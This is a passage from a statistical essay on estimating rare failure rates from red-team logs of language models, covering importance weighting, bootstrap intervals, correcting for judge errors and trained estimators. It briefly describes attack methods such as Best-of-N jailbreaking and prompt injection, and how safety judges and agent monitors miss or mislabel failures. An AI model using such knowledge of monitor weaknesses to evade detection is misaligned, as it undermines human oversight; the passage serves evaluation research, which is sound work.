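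The same 160 requests also illustrate poor measurement validity, because many were not harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Among ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests partly measures how often a model answers legitimate questions.

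Comparisons between regions of one log need the same scrutiny. If experts attacked region B and novices attacked region A, the difference between failure rates of 2.5% and 2.0% could reflect the attackers' skill, even with enough attempts to rule out chance.

### Weighting failures by their chance of selection

Survey statisticians have a remedy for deliberately uneven sampling. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, counts each observed failure as one over the probability that the sampling would select it. For a pool of N inputs that represents the target distribution,

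estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/pᵢ over the observed failures,

where pᵢ is the selection probability of input i. An input with a 1 in 99 chance of selection appears in one sample out of 99 on average, so counting it as 99 whenever it appears gives the right total in the long run.

Suppose region A's 2,000 attempts came from a pool of 100,000 inputs. A classifier marked 1,000 inputs as suspicious, and the red team tested all of them. Each of the other 99,000 had a 1 in 99 chance of selection, which produced another 1,000 attempts. If 38 of the 40 failures came from suspicious inputs and two from the rest, the estimate is

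(38 × 1 + 2 × 99) / 100,000 = 0.24%.

The raw rate was 2.0%, and its exact interval of 1.4% to 2.7% excludes the weighted estimate. But weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on two failures, which supply 84% of the total. Without one of them, the estimate would have been 0.14%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which applies similar weights to deliberately generated failures, warns that the sampling must be able to reach the failures and that the variance is large when a few of them carry most of the weight.

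Pinterest uses weighting every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a classifier. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's probability above zero, even for items the classifier has not scored. Because the estimate divides by the selection probability, a classifier that gets worse tends to widen the interval but does not bias the estimate.

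### Waymo's interval for weighted failures

The binomial formula does not give a valid interval for a weighted estimate, because the failures no longer count equally. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at Waymo, a driverless-car company, in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. They wanted to estimate how many incidents, such as the car holding up traffic, a new version of the software would cause per million miles. Waymo has logs of tens of millions of miles, far more than it can simulate, and people can review only a fraction of the simulations, so the company samples in two stages.

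1. A machine-learning model gives each short stretch of logged driving a probability s of selection, higher in busy surroundings. A simulator replays the selected stretches with the new software driving.
2. An automatic filter picks out candidate incidents from the simulations. Another model gives each candidate a probability h of human review, higher for likely incidents, and reviewers decide which of the selected candidates are real.

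A stretch passes both stages with probability s × h, so each confirmed incident has a weight of 1/(s × h). The estimate is unbiased if the automatic filter catches every real incident. Incidents it misses have no chance of review.

If Waymo repeated the sampling, both the number of confirmed incidents and their weights would change. Chen and colleagues assume that the stretches are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. The weighted total is then a sum of random weights with a Poisson number of terms, so it follows a compound Poisson distribution. They note that this still holds approximately if the number of stretches is not exactly Poisson.

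An existing method, the Poisson bootstrap, multiplies each observed weight by a random Poisson count with a mean of one, adds up the results, and takes percentiles over many repetitions. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it returns only zero when nobody has observed a failure. Chen and colleagues propose an exponential bootstrap instead:

1. List the weights w₁, …, wₙ of the observed failures, and choose a "next weight" w* for one further failure that the sample did not contain.
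2. Draw n + 1 independent random numbers e₁, …, eₙ₊₁ from the exponential distribution with a mean of one.
3. Compute L = w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ and U = L + w*eₙ₊₁.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of L to the 97.5th percentile of U.

The exponential numbers come from an argument about waiting times. If events arrive at random, one per minute on average, and x of them arrive in the first λ minutes, then λ must lie between the arrival times of events x and x + 1. The gaps between arrivals follow the exponential distribution, so a sum of x exponential numbers gives a lower value for λ and a sum of x + 1 gives an upper value. The argument holds the observed count fixed and treats the arrival times as random. R. A. Fisher introduced this approach in the 1930s, and its coverage is generally approximate, without a guarantee.

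When all the weights are equal, the method reproduces the exact interval for a Poisson count. Each failure in regions B and C would add 1/40 to the rate, so its weight is 1/40. B's interval is 0.06% to 13.9% and C's is 0% to 9.2%, both slightly wider than the exact binomial intervals. C's one-sided limit is 7.5%, which matches the rule of three. For region A, with the weights above and a next weight of 99, the exponential bootstrap gives 0.06% to 0.75%, while the Poisson bootstrap gives 0.03% to 0.54%. The interval is wide despite the 40 failures because it depends mostly on two of them.

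The cautious choice for the next weight is the largest possible one, but it is often so large that the upper limit becomes useless. Chen and colleagues recommend the largest observed weight or an estimate of the root-mean-square weight, whichever is greater. To make that estimate, they assume that an input's selection probability is proportional to r^γ, where r is the probability that the input is a real incident. A γ of 0 means uniform sampling, and 0.5 gives the smallest variance. Values above 0.5 mean greedy sampling, which favours likely incidents more than is efficient.

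Chen and colleagues also want intervals to be monotone, meaning that adding a new category of failures should raise both limits. Popular older methods do not guarantee this. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 short delays with a weight of 1 each and one long delay with a weight of 100. The original 1997 Gamma method gives a 90% lower limit of 84 for short delays but 68 for all delays, even though the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The limit falls because the method summarises the weights by their mean and variance, and one heavy event greatly increases the variance. The weighted Gamma method, which the exponential bootstrap extends to continuously varying weights, gives 103 for all delays. In Waymo's data, adding one heavy incident to 38 lighter ones lowered the 95% lower limit from 135 to 103 under an extension of the original method, but raised it from 137 to 202 under the exponential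 bootstrap. A red team that publishes rates for separate regions alongside a total could face the same contradiction.

To check coverage, Chen and colleagues simulated a million candidates per million miles, of which about 1,000 were real incidents, with budgets to review up to 5% of them. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and computed 90% intervals, which should miss the true rate 10% of the time. At the smallest budgets, the Poisson bootstrap missed it almost every time. The exponential bootstrap's miss rate stayed near or below 10% in most settings, but its intervals were wider. The extended Gamma method performed about equally well. A variant called mid-p did best when sampling was close to uniform, but missed too often when sampling was greedy.

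The exponential bootstrap also had poor coverage under greedy sampling. When the true γ was 0.9 and the analyst assumed 0.5, the interval missed the true rate more than 35% of the time at some budgets between 0.06% and 0.2%. Under another greedy design, no method had adequate coverage until the budget was fairly large. These conditions are realistic, since Waymo's historical data gave a γ of 0.9 in the case study. Red teams look for failures on purpose, so their sampling is probably at least as greedy.

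### What red-team logs lack

Waymo's method works because Waymo knows every selection probability. Human attackers try whatever occurs to them, so nobody knows how likely they were to try a particular prompt. An automated attacker is more promising, since a language model assigns a probability to every text it generates. But the analyst also needs the probability of that text under the target distribution, and the ratio of the two can be enormous or impossible to estimate.

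Attackers also learn as they go, so a success on attempt 10 makes similar attempts more likely later. At Waymo, the result of one simulation does not affect the chance of selecting another stretch of driving. An attacker that logged its updated selection probabilities at every step could still produce valid weights. But its attempts would not be independent, so the compound Poisson model would not describe the total and the interval's simulated coverage would not apply.

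No weighting scheme can correct for region D if the red team had no chance of choosing an input there. The weight would be one divided by zero, and no failure in D could enter the sum. If D accounts for 5% of the target distribution, the weighted estimate omits between zero and five percentage points of the overall failure rate, and the omission can't be detected from the calculation.

### How judges swamp a rare failure rate

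A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its recall, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will report on average

observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the observed rate is about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the true rate, even though the judge misses about a quarter of the real failures, and 93% of the flagged responses are acceptable. On a test set in which half the responses were failures, 99% of the same judge's flags would be correct. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of judges that look for hidden intentions in model responses, reports that the share of correct flags also falls sharply for GPT-4.1 when the behaviour's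 share of responses drops from 50% to 5%. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all detections false, so Pinterest concentrates on reducing false positives.

In small regions, a single mistake can change the result. Even if none of region B's 40 responses were failures, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would flag at least one of them 33% of the time, so B's only recorded failure could easily be a mistake. Weighting magnifies such errors. In the weighted version of region A, this judge would flag about ten acceptable responses among the 1,000 unsuspicious inputs. Each has a weight of 99, so together they would raise the estimate by about one percentage point. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest therefore sends the detections that most influence the estimate to human experts.

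### Correcting for the judge, and what the correction costs

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (1.075% − 1%) / 0.75 recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate greatly changes the result. If the analyst believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.23%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point requires about 38,000 responses that humans have labeled acceptable.

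The interval has to include this uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the variance from the log to the variance from the human-labelled calibration set. In terms of failures, with q for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts, and m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

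[ q(1 − q)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Suppose region A's 40 failures were a judge's verdicts, and that when people checked the judge, it caught 76 of 100 failures and wrongly flagged five of 500 acceptable responses. The corrected rate is 1.3%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also adds a few invented observations to stabilise the calculation near zero, runs from 0% to 2.7%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, it would run from 0.6% to 2.3%. Checking the judge on 5,000 acceptable responses instead of 500, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would give an interval of 0.5% to 2.4%. Checking more failures would hardly narrow the interval, because the recall term is multiplied by θ², and θ is small.

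A bootstrap can also carry the calibration uncertainty into the final interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the papers, redrew the judge's two error rates from binomial distributions based on the calibration results, and applied the correction. This method would fail for a judge with no false positives in the calibration set, because every redrawn false positive rate would be zero.

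The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it amplifies errors more when that difference is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this divisor before relying on a corrected rate, because the variance grows with one over its square. A divisor of 0.75 multiplies the standard error from the log by 1.3, and a divisor of 0.1 multiplies it by 10. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. On biology questions, the divisor for one judge was 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of his comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

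Regions can differ in the same way, since each has its own style of attack, so error rates measured on A's responses may not hold in B or C. For regions this small, people can simply read all 40 responses themselves.

### How unstable the verdicts are

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can create a false difference between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, both models fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it produces more false positives on the first and misses more failures on the second.

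In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdicts vary in practice, using Garak, a popular open-source tool that attacks models automatically. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They labelled the same responses with both Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and a Grok-4.1 judge. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category that tests whether models go along with false claims, they differed on 97% of responses.

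In the 22 unstable categories, Erez and colleagues compared the verdicts of Garak's evaluators and Grok with those of a third evaluator, GPT-5.2. Garak's evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok 89%, although Garak's agreed more often in four categories. These "accuracy" figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%, which is respectable for comparing evaluators but far too low for measuring rare failures. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged ten of the 200 responses, so its false-positive rate on that sample was at least 5%.

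The paper's error bars reach ±33 percentage points. Their half-width is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, which allows for the possibility that every disagreement goes in the same direction. The bars are not confidence intervals, because they leave out sampling noise and have no stated coverage.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) relied on human labels instead. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests, and kept only the responses that the automatic judge StrongREJECT had flagged. People labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other safety judges then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average did little better than chance. One of them was right 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on plain requests to a larger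 Gemma model.

The selection makes these judges look worse than they would on a whole log. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, which is easy to grade, and the researchers excluded responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. We therefore cannot use the study to estimate the recall or false-positive rate that the correction formula needs. Its 22% figure is still alarming for anyone who counts flagged responses as failures. If it applied to region A, only about nine of the 40 flagged responses would be real failures.

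Attack methods can exploit a judge's mistakes even when nobody intends them to. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. The more harmless responses it collects, the more likely the judge is to flag one by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

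Missed failures matter most when the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and found that it detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Nobody can use such a judge's report of 0% to bound the true failure rate without independent human labels. Region C's upper limit would rise from 7.2% to 9.5% with a measured recall of 76%, and to 36% with a recall of 20%.

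Reviewing randomly chosen responses, regardless of the judge's verdict, can reveal missed failures. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental-health chatbot with a judge that looked for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts read 600 random conversations, and the rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of conversations with a missed risk. This limit does not establish the judge's recall, because if fewer than 0.5% of conversations involved such a risk, the judge could have missed every one without exceeding it.

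## How does a bootstrapped ensemble of trained estimators produce an interval for a region?

Region B's exact interval runs from 0.06% to 13.2%, which is too wide to be very useful. It uses only B's 40 attempts, although some of the other 2,040 in the log may be similar. A trained estimator uses the whole log, so its prediction for B draws partly on similar attempts in other regions. Refitting the estimator to many resamples of the log shows how much this prediction depends on which attempts the log happens to contain.

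### The procedure

1. Describe each attempt by features, such as its topic, length, attack style or position in an embedding, and pair them with the verdict.
2. Draw a resample of the log, with replacement and of the same size. If attempts come in families, draw whole families.
3. Fit an estimator to the resample. This is member k of the ensemble, and fₖ(x) is its predicted probability of failure for input x.
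4. Take M inputs x₁, …, x_M from the region's target distribution and compute the member's prediction for each. Use the same inputs for every member.
5. Average the predictions within the member: rₖ = [fₖ(x₁) + … + fₖ(x_M)] / M.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are K members, and sort the averages r₁, …, r_K.
7. Report their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

The inputs in step 4 need no responses or verdicts, so they take little effort to collect. The analyst can also use them to correct for the attackers' choices. If the estimator has learned separate failure rates for a region's weaker and stronger attacks, the analyst can average those rates in the proportions found in deployment. This works only if the features record which kind of attack each input is. It doesn't correct for the judge's mistakes, because the estimator learns to predict the judge's verdicts. An analyst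 who wants to correct for those mistakes has to do so in every member of the ensemble, before step 7.

The percentiles also require many members. With 1,000 members, 25 lie below the lower limit. Twenty members are too few to estimate the 2.5th percentile, and the range from the lowest to the highest contains on average only about 90% of the distribution they come from.

### Why averaging comes before the percentiles

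Computing an interval for each input and then combining the intervals gives the wrong interval for the region, because a member's errors at nearby inputs are correlated. If a resample contains unusually many role-play attacks that produced failures, the member fitted to it will predict too high a failure rate for every role-play attack in the region.

Suppose that predictions for each input vary across members with a standard deviation s, and that predictions for any two inputs have a correlation c. The variance of a member's regional average is then

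s² × [c + (1 − c)/M].

With s = 2 percentage points, c = 0.5 and M = 1,000, the standard deviation of the average is 1.4 points. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would get 0.06 points, and could make the interval as narrow as desired by adding untested inputs. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits of the separate intervals gives an interval that is too wide, as if the errors were perfectly correlated and the standard deviation were 2 points. Averaging within each member gives the right answer without an estimate of c.

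The same rule applies to a total over several regions. Each member uses the same estimator for every region, so its errors in A and B are related. The analyst should therefore add up each member's estimates across the regions before taking percentiles.

### What borrowed evidence does for region B

In the extreme case, the estimator's features cannot distinguish B's attacks from A's. It then predicts one rate for both, which in this log is 41 failures in 2,040 attempts, or 2.0%, and the bootstrap interval for B shrinks to between 1.4% and 2.6%. This narrow interval is justified if the two kinds of attack really have the same failure rate, because A's 2,000 attempts are then relevant to B.

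But suppose B's true rate is 8%, which is well inside B's exact interval. Every resample still contains about 2,000 attempts from A, and every member predicts roughly 2% for B. Because all the members make the same error, it doesn't increase their spread, and the percentile interval can't account for it.

Borrowing can make the estimate more accurate but the interval unreliable. If B's true rate is 4%, an estimate from 40 attempts is typically off by 3.1 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by only about 2.0. The pooled estimate is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a single number, but the pooled interval would almost never contain 4%.

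Research on medical prediction models shows both effects. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied how well such a model performs for small groups of patients, defined by age, sex and race. They fitted an "evaluation model" to all the patients together, describing how the medical model's scores depend on group membership and on whether the patient has the condition. They computed each group's performance from the fitted model, then repeated both steps on bootstrap resamples. This is the same procedure as above, apart from the medical setting and the performance measures.

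To check the results, they simulated five million patients, treated the medical model's performance in that population as the truth, and estimated it from samples of 10,000 or fewer. The estimates were generally more accurate than ones computed from each group's own patients, especially for small groups. Their intervals were also narrower, but slightly overconfident. In two of the six settings, the medical model's scores depended on combinations of characteristics, such as race together with age. In those settings, an evaluation model that only added up separate effects had much larger errors in one performance measure than estimates from each group's own patients, even for some of the larger groups.

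Miller and colleagues recommend testing the evaluation model on held-out patients and returning to the direct method in any group where a simple description of that group's own data predicts better. This check caught the bad cases in their simulation, but it can expose a poor fit only when the group has enough data. Region B's log, with its one failure, is about three times as likely at a failure rate of 2% as at 8%, so the check would favour the borrowed estimate even if the true rate were 8%.

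Stable predictions can still have this kind of error. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to recognise spam. In one forest, each split in a tree could use only five randomly chosen features out of 57. Its predictions varied little with the training sample, with standard errors almost all below 0.1, but for some emails it only weakly favoured the label that a less restricted forest gave confidently. Wager and colleagues conclude that the first forest was probably limited by bias, and that more training data would not have made its predictions more confident.

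A compromise is to rely more on the regression in small groups and more on direct counts in large ones. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) compared the options on language models, drawing small evaluation sets 1,000 times from larger datasets whose full results served as the truth. Regression tended to beat direct counting in small groups but not always in larger ones. The paper also tested empirical Bayes, which combines the two using weights estimated from the data. Such combinations give good estimates, but confidence intervals for them are harder to construct. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) used the James-Stein estimator, a combination that pulls each group's result towards a common value, as a baseline. The paper found no standard way to put a confidence interval around this estimator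 because it is biased.

### Fitting an estimator to 41 failures

The log contains 2,080 attempts but only 41 failures, and the small number of failures limits the estimator. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, illustrates this with three datasets in which 2% of cases are events. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. When a reader asked what to do with two events among 214 people, Allison replied that sometimes one has to give up.

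A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per coefficient. By that rule, 41 failures would support only four coefficients, but a text embedding has hundreds of dimensions. Leitgöb (2019), in *Analysis of Rare Events*, reviews simulations that supported relaxing the rule to five events and others that found serious bias above ten, and concludes that no fixed number guarantees accurate estimates. A model with that many features therefore needs some penalty on large coefficients, which introduces its own bias.

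A logistic regression can mislead even with few features. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that it can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, even with samples in the thousands. Bias in the coefficients lowers the estimated probabilities, and the usual way of converting coefficients to probabilities lowers them further because it ignores the coefficients' uncertainty. The error doesn't show in the average prediction over the whole log, because an ordinary fit always reproduces the overall share of failures in its own data. Underestimates for some inputs therefore come with overestimates for others, and a region with little data may get either.

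A worse problem, called perfect separation, arises when a feature completely divides failures from non-failures. Leitgöb gives the example of a risk factor present in 20 people, five of whom have the event, and absent in 80, none of whom do. The best-fitting coefficient is infinite, because any finite value gives the 80 a probability of the event above zero. Software then stops at some arbitrary large number. The data alone cannot settle whether the zeros are an accident of sampling, which more data would fix, or whether the event is impossible without the risk factor.

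A feature that identifies region C has this problem in the original log. A feature that identifies region B has it in the roughly 37% of resamples that omit B's only failure. Estimators trained on those resamples predict a failure rate of essentially zero for B. Decision trees do not produce infinite coefficients, but a branch with no failures also predicts zero unless the software adds a correction.

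**Firth's penalty.** The usual remedy is one that David Firth proposed in 1993. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients β that maximise the likelihood L(β), the probability of the observed verdicts. Firth's version maximises

L(β) × √det I(β),

where I(β) is the information matrix, which measures how much the attempts reveal about the coefficients. The second factor is largest when the predicted probabilities are near one half, so it pulls the coefficients back from infinity. If the only features are markers for the regions, the effect is the same as adding half a failure and half a non-failure to each region. B's estimate becomes 1.5/41, or 3.7%, and C's becomes 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

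Firth's penalty makes every fit finite, but it raises small probabilities. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in a table with a large group and a small one, and proposed two corrections. FLIC keeps Firth's coefficients but resets the intercept so that the average prediction matches the data. FLAC keeps the invented observations but adds a feature that distinguishes them from the real ones.

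| Method | Large group (5 events in 100) | Small group (1 event in 5) | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

Both corrections restore the average, but in the small group they differ by six percentage points, one above the observed share and the other below it. The choice of correction matters more there than anywhere else in the table, and small groups are where an analyst most needs the estimator. King and Zeng prefer a method that averages each prediction over the uncertainty in the coefficients. Puhr and colleagues calculate that this method's average prediction is too high by exactly twice as much as Firth's. King and Zeng accept some of this bias because they expect smaller errors overall.

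None of these corrections makes the bootstrap percentile interval trustworthy. Suppose we resample B's 40 attempts and apply Firth's penalty each time. The middle 95% of resamples contain between zero and three failures, so the interval runs from 0.5/41 to 3.5/41, or 1.2% to 8.5%. The exact interval extends further at both ends.

Another option is to resample separately within each region. This keeps 40 attempts in B every time, which suits a red team that fixed the number of attempts per region in advance, but a resample can still leave out B's failure. Drawing failures and non-failures separately guarantees 41 failures overall, but it also fixes the overall failure rate, so the spread across resamples no longer reflects chance variation in that rate.

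The fractional weights of Xu and colleagues avoid both faults because they keep B's failure in every resample while still letting the weighted number of failures vary. They make little difference for a continuous feature. In the company default data, the ordinary interval for a measure of credit risk was −1.82 to −1.09, and the fractional interval was −1.81 to −1.09.

An analyst may also want to discard some non-failures, for instance because people have to check each verdict. King and Zeng show that failures carry more information, so it is efficient to keep all of them and a random sample of the rest. Among 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were at war, and researchers could drop nearly all the peaceful ones with little loss. The fitted intercept is then too high, and the correction is to subtract

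ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (y/(1 − y)) ],

where τ is the share of failures in the full log and y is the share in the reduced one. If we keep the 41 failures and 410 of the 2,039 non-failures, y is 9.1%, τ is 2.0%, and the correction is 1.6. A prediction of 9.1% becomes 2.0%. The inputs have to come from the same source in both groups. If the failures came from expert attackers and the non-failures from a public benchmark, the estimator would learn to recognise experts.

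### The variance of one member and of the average

Many analysts report the average of all the members as their estimate, a technique called bagging, and use the members' percentiles as its interval. This interval can greatly overstate the average's sampling variation, because the average varies less from sample to sample than any single member does.

Suppose the whole exercise were repeated many times with fresh logs. Across these repetitions, a single member's estimate has variance v, and the estimates of two members of the same ensemble have correlation ρ. With very many members, the variance of their average is ρv, as Wager and colleagues explain for random forests. The variance among members within one ensemble estimates the remainder, (1 − ρ)v. For plain counting, ρ is about one half, so the two quantities are about equal and the ordinary bootstrap can use the second to estimate the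 first. Logistic regression on a large log behaves similarly. Decision trees are less stable, which lowers ρ. If v is 5 squared percentage points and ρ is 0.2, the ensemble average has a standard error of 1 point, while its members have a standard deviation of 2 points.

The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of the average directly, from members that already exist. Let Nᵢ be the number of times attempt i appears in a member's resample, and r the member's regional average. Then

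variance of the ensemble average ≈ the sum over all attempts of Cov(Nᵢ, r)².

The covariance measures how much the estimate depends on attempt i. If members trained on two copies of that attempt predict higher rates than members trained without it, removing it from the log would have lowered the estimate.

When the formula is applied to plain counting in region B, the covariance is 2.44 percentage points for the attempt that failed and −0.06 for each of the other 39. The squares of these covariances add up to the variance, and the single failure contributes 97.5% of it. The square root of the variance is 2.5 points, which is the usual standard error. An interval based on it is therefore the normal interval, with the same impossible negative rates. The infinitesimal jackknife gives the right variance for a bagged estimator, but it does not correct for a skewed distribution near zero.

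It also needs many members. With too few, chance correlations between Nᵢ and r make every squared covariance too large, and there are 2,080 of them to add up. Wager and colleagues show that the total is too high by about

n × (variance among the members) / K.

In the decision-tree example, with n = 2,080 and K = 1,000, the excess is 2.08 × 4, or 8.3 squared points, on top of a true variance of 1. The analyst would report a standard error of 3 points instead of 1. Because the excess is predictable, the analyst can subtract it. The number of members needed then grows in proportion to n instead of n^1.5, which for this log is 2,080 instead of about 95,000, before constant factors.

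In Wager and colleagues' analysis of a cholesterol trial with 164 participants, the corrected formula gave a reasonable estimate with 500 members, while the estimate from an uncorrected version of the ordinary jackknife was too high by a factor of about two. The corrected formula also works when members differ in their random seeds as well as their data. Seed differences widen the members' spread, but their effect on the covariances averages out with enough members.

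Both approaches can be slow when the estimator takes a lot of compute to fit. Miller and colleagues avoid refitting by drawing many plausible sets of coefficients from one Bayesian fit. For each resample, they reweight these sets by how well each fits the resampled data. The resulting intervals closely matched those from full refitting, and both were slightly overconfident.

### A precedent in structural engineering

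Engineers who estimate the chance that a building or machine will fail also have few tests, because each test may be a long computer simulation. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (Wagner, Marelli and colleagues, 2021) bounds this probability region by region. The method starts with a function g(x) that is positive when the building or machine survives conditions x and zero or negative when it fails.

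1. Simulate a small number of conditions and fit a polynomial that approximates g.
2. Split the space of conditions in two, run more simulations in each part, and fit a further polynomial there to correct the remaining error.
3. In each final region, refit the last polynomial to many bootstrap resamples of its simulations.
4. Use each refitted polynomial to calculate the share of conditions in the region that lead to failure.
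5. Within each bootstrap replicate, add up the regions' failure probabilities, weighted by how likely conditions are to fall in each region. Take percentiles of the totals.

Averaging over a region comes first and taking percentiles comes last, as with red-team logs. The algorithm keeps splitting the region that contributes most to the variance of the total. Wagner and colleagues compared their results with reference values computed from 1.6 million to 100 million simulations.

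| Problem | Reference (failures per million) | Bootstrap interval (per million) | Simulations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with four failure regions | 4,460 | 4,430 to 4,470 | 270 |
| Piecewise linear function | 32 | 31.6 to 31.6 | 480 |
| Five-storey frame | 1.49 | 1.20 to 1.64 | 480 |
| Plate with a hole | 3.75 | 3.26 to 5.47 | 1,400 |

The method bounds a probability of about one in a million with 480 simulations, whereas exact counting would need about three million clean trials to get an upper limit that low. It can do this because each simulation gives a value of g, which measures how close the structure came to failing, so a polynomial can locate the boundary of the failure region from conditions that were all safe. Repeating a simulation also gives the same result. A red-team verdict is usually just a yes or no, and repeating the attempt may reverse it. A judge's severity score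 is closer to g, if the score rises smoothly as an input approaches one that causes failure.

Wagner and colleagues warn that every bootstrap replicate can miss an existing failure region. The variance there is then far too small, so an algorithm that uses the variance to decide where to search will never search that region. Their algorithm therefore ignores the variance when the estimated probability stops changing over three successive rounds, and instead splits the region that contains the largest share of likely conditions.

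### What red-team studies do at present

No published study appears to apply the whole procedure to a red-team log. Recent work on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, uses the bootstrap without a trained estimator. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) resamples its 90 test cases 10,000 times, keeping all versions of a case together, and recomputes the attack success rates each time. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) resamples both the test items and the runs of its automated attackers, because a new run would have found different attacks. It states that the intervals hold only for the three attackers it used. Neither method uses results from other categories to help estimate the rate in a category with few tests.

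The closest use of a trained estimator is in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026). Broadwater and Broadwater asked whether five responses per prompt are enough to predict which apparently safe prompts will fail later. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then trained an estimator built from boosted decision trees to predict failure from each prompt's wording and embedding. When the estimator scored a prompt, its training data excluded that prompt and others with the same intent. In a separate run, they collected 150 responses to each prompt.

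Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in Qwen's first five responses, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer run. Among the tenth of prompts that the estimator scored highest, 41% did. For Gemma, the figures were 3.8% overall and 7.1% in the top tenth. The estimator therefore found real differences between prompts with identical logs. Much of the information came from similarity alone. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five nearest known failures found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.5 times for the estimator. This is direct evidence for the assumption behind borrowing, at least for these prompts and models.

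The study does not produce failure rates or intervals for them. Broadwater and Broadwater use the scores only to rank prompts and do not treat them as calibrated probabilities. They bootstrapped their results and report that prompts in the top tenth for Qwen were 2.3 to 2.8 times as likely as average to contain a hidden failure. But they resampled the finished predictions without refitting the estimator, so the interval does not reflect how much the ranking would change with a different set of first responses. Some high-scoring prompts may also be ones whose responses the judge tends to mislabel, since it agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and one mistaken flag among 150 responses is enough to create a hidden failure.

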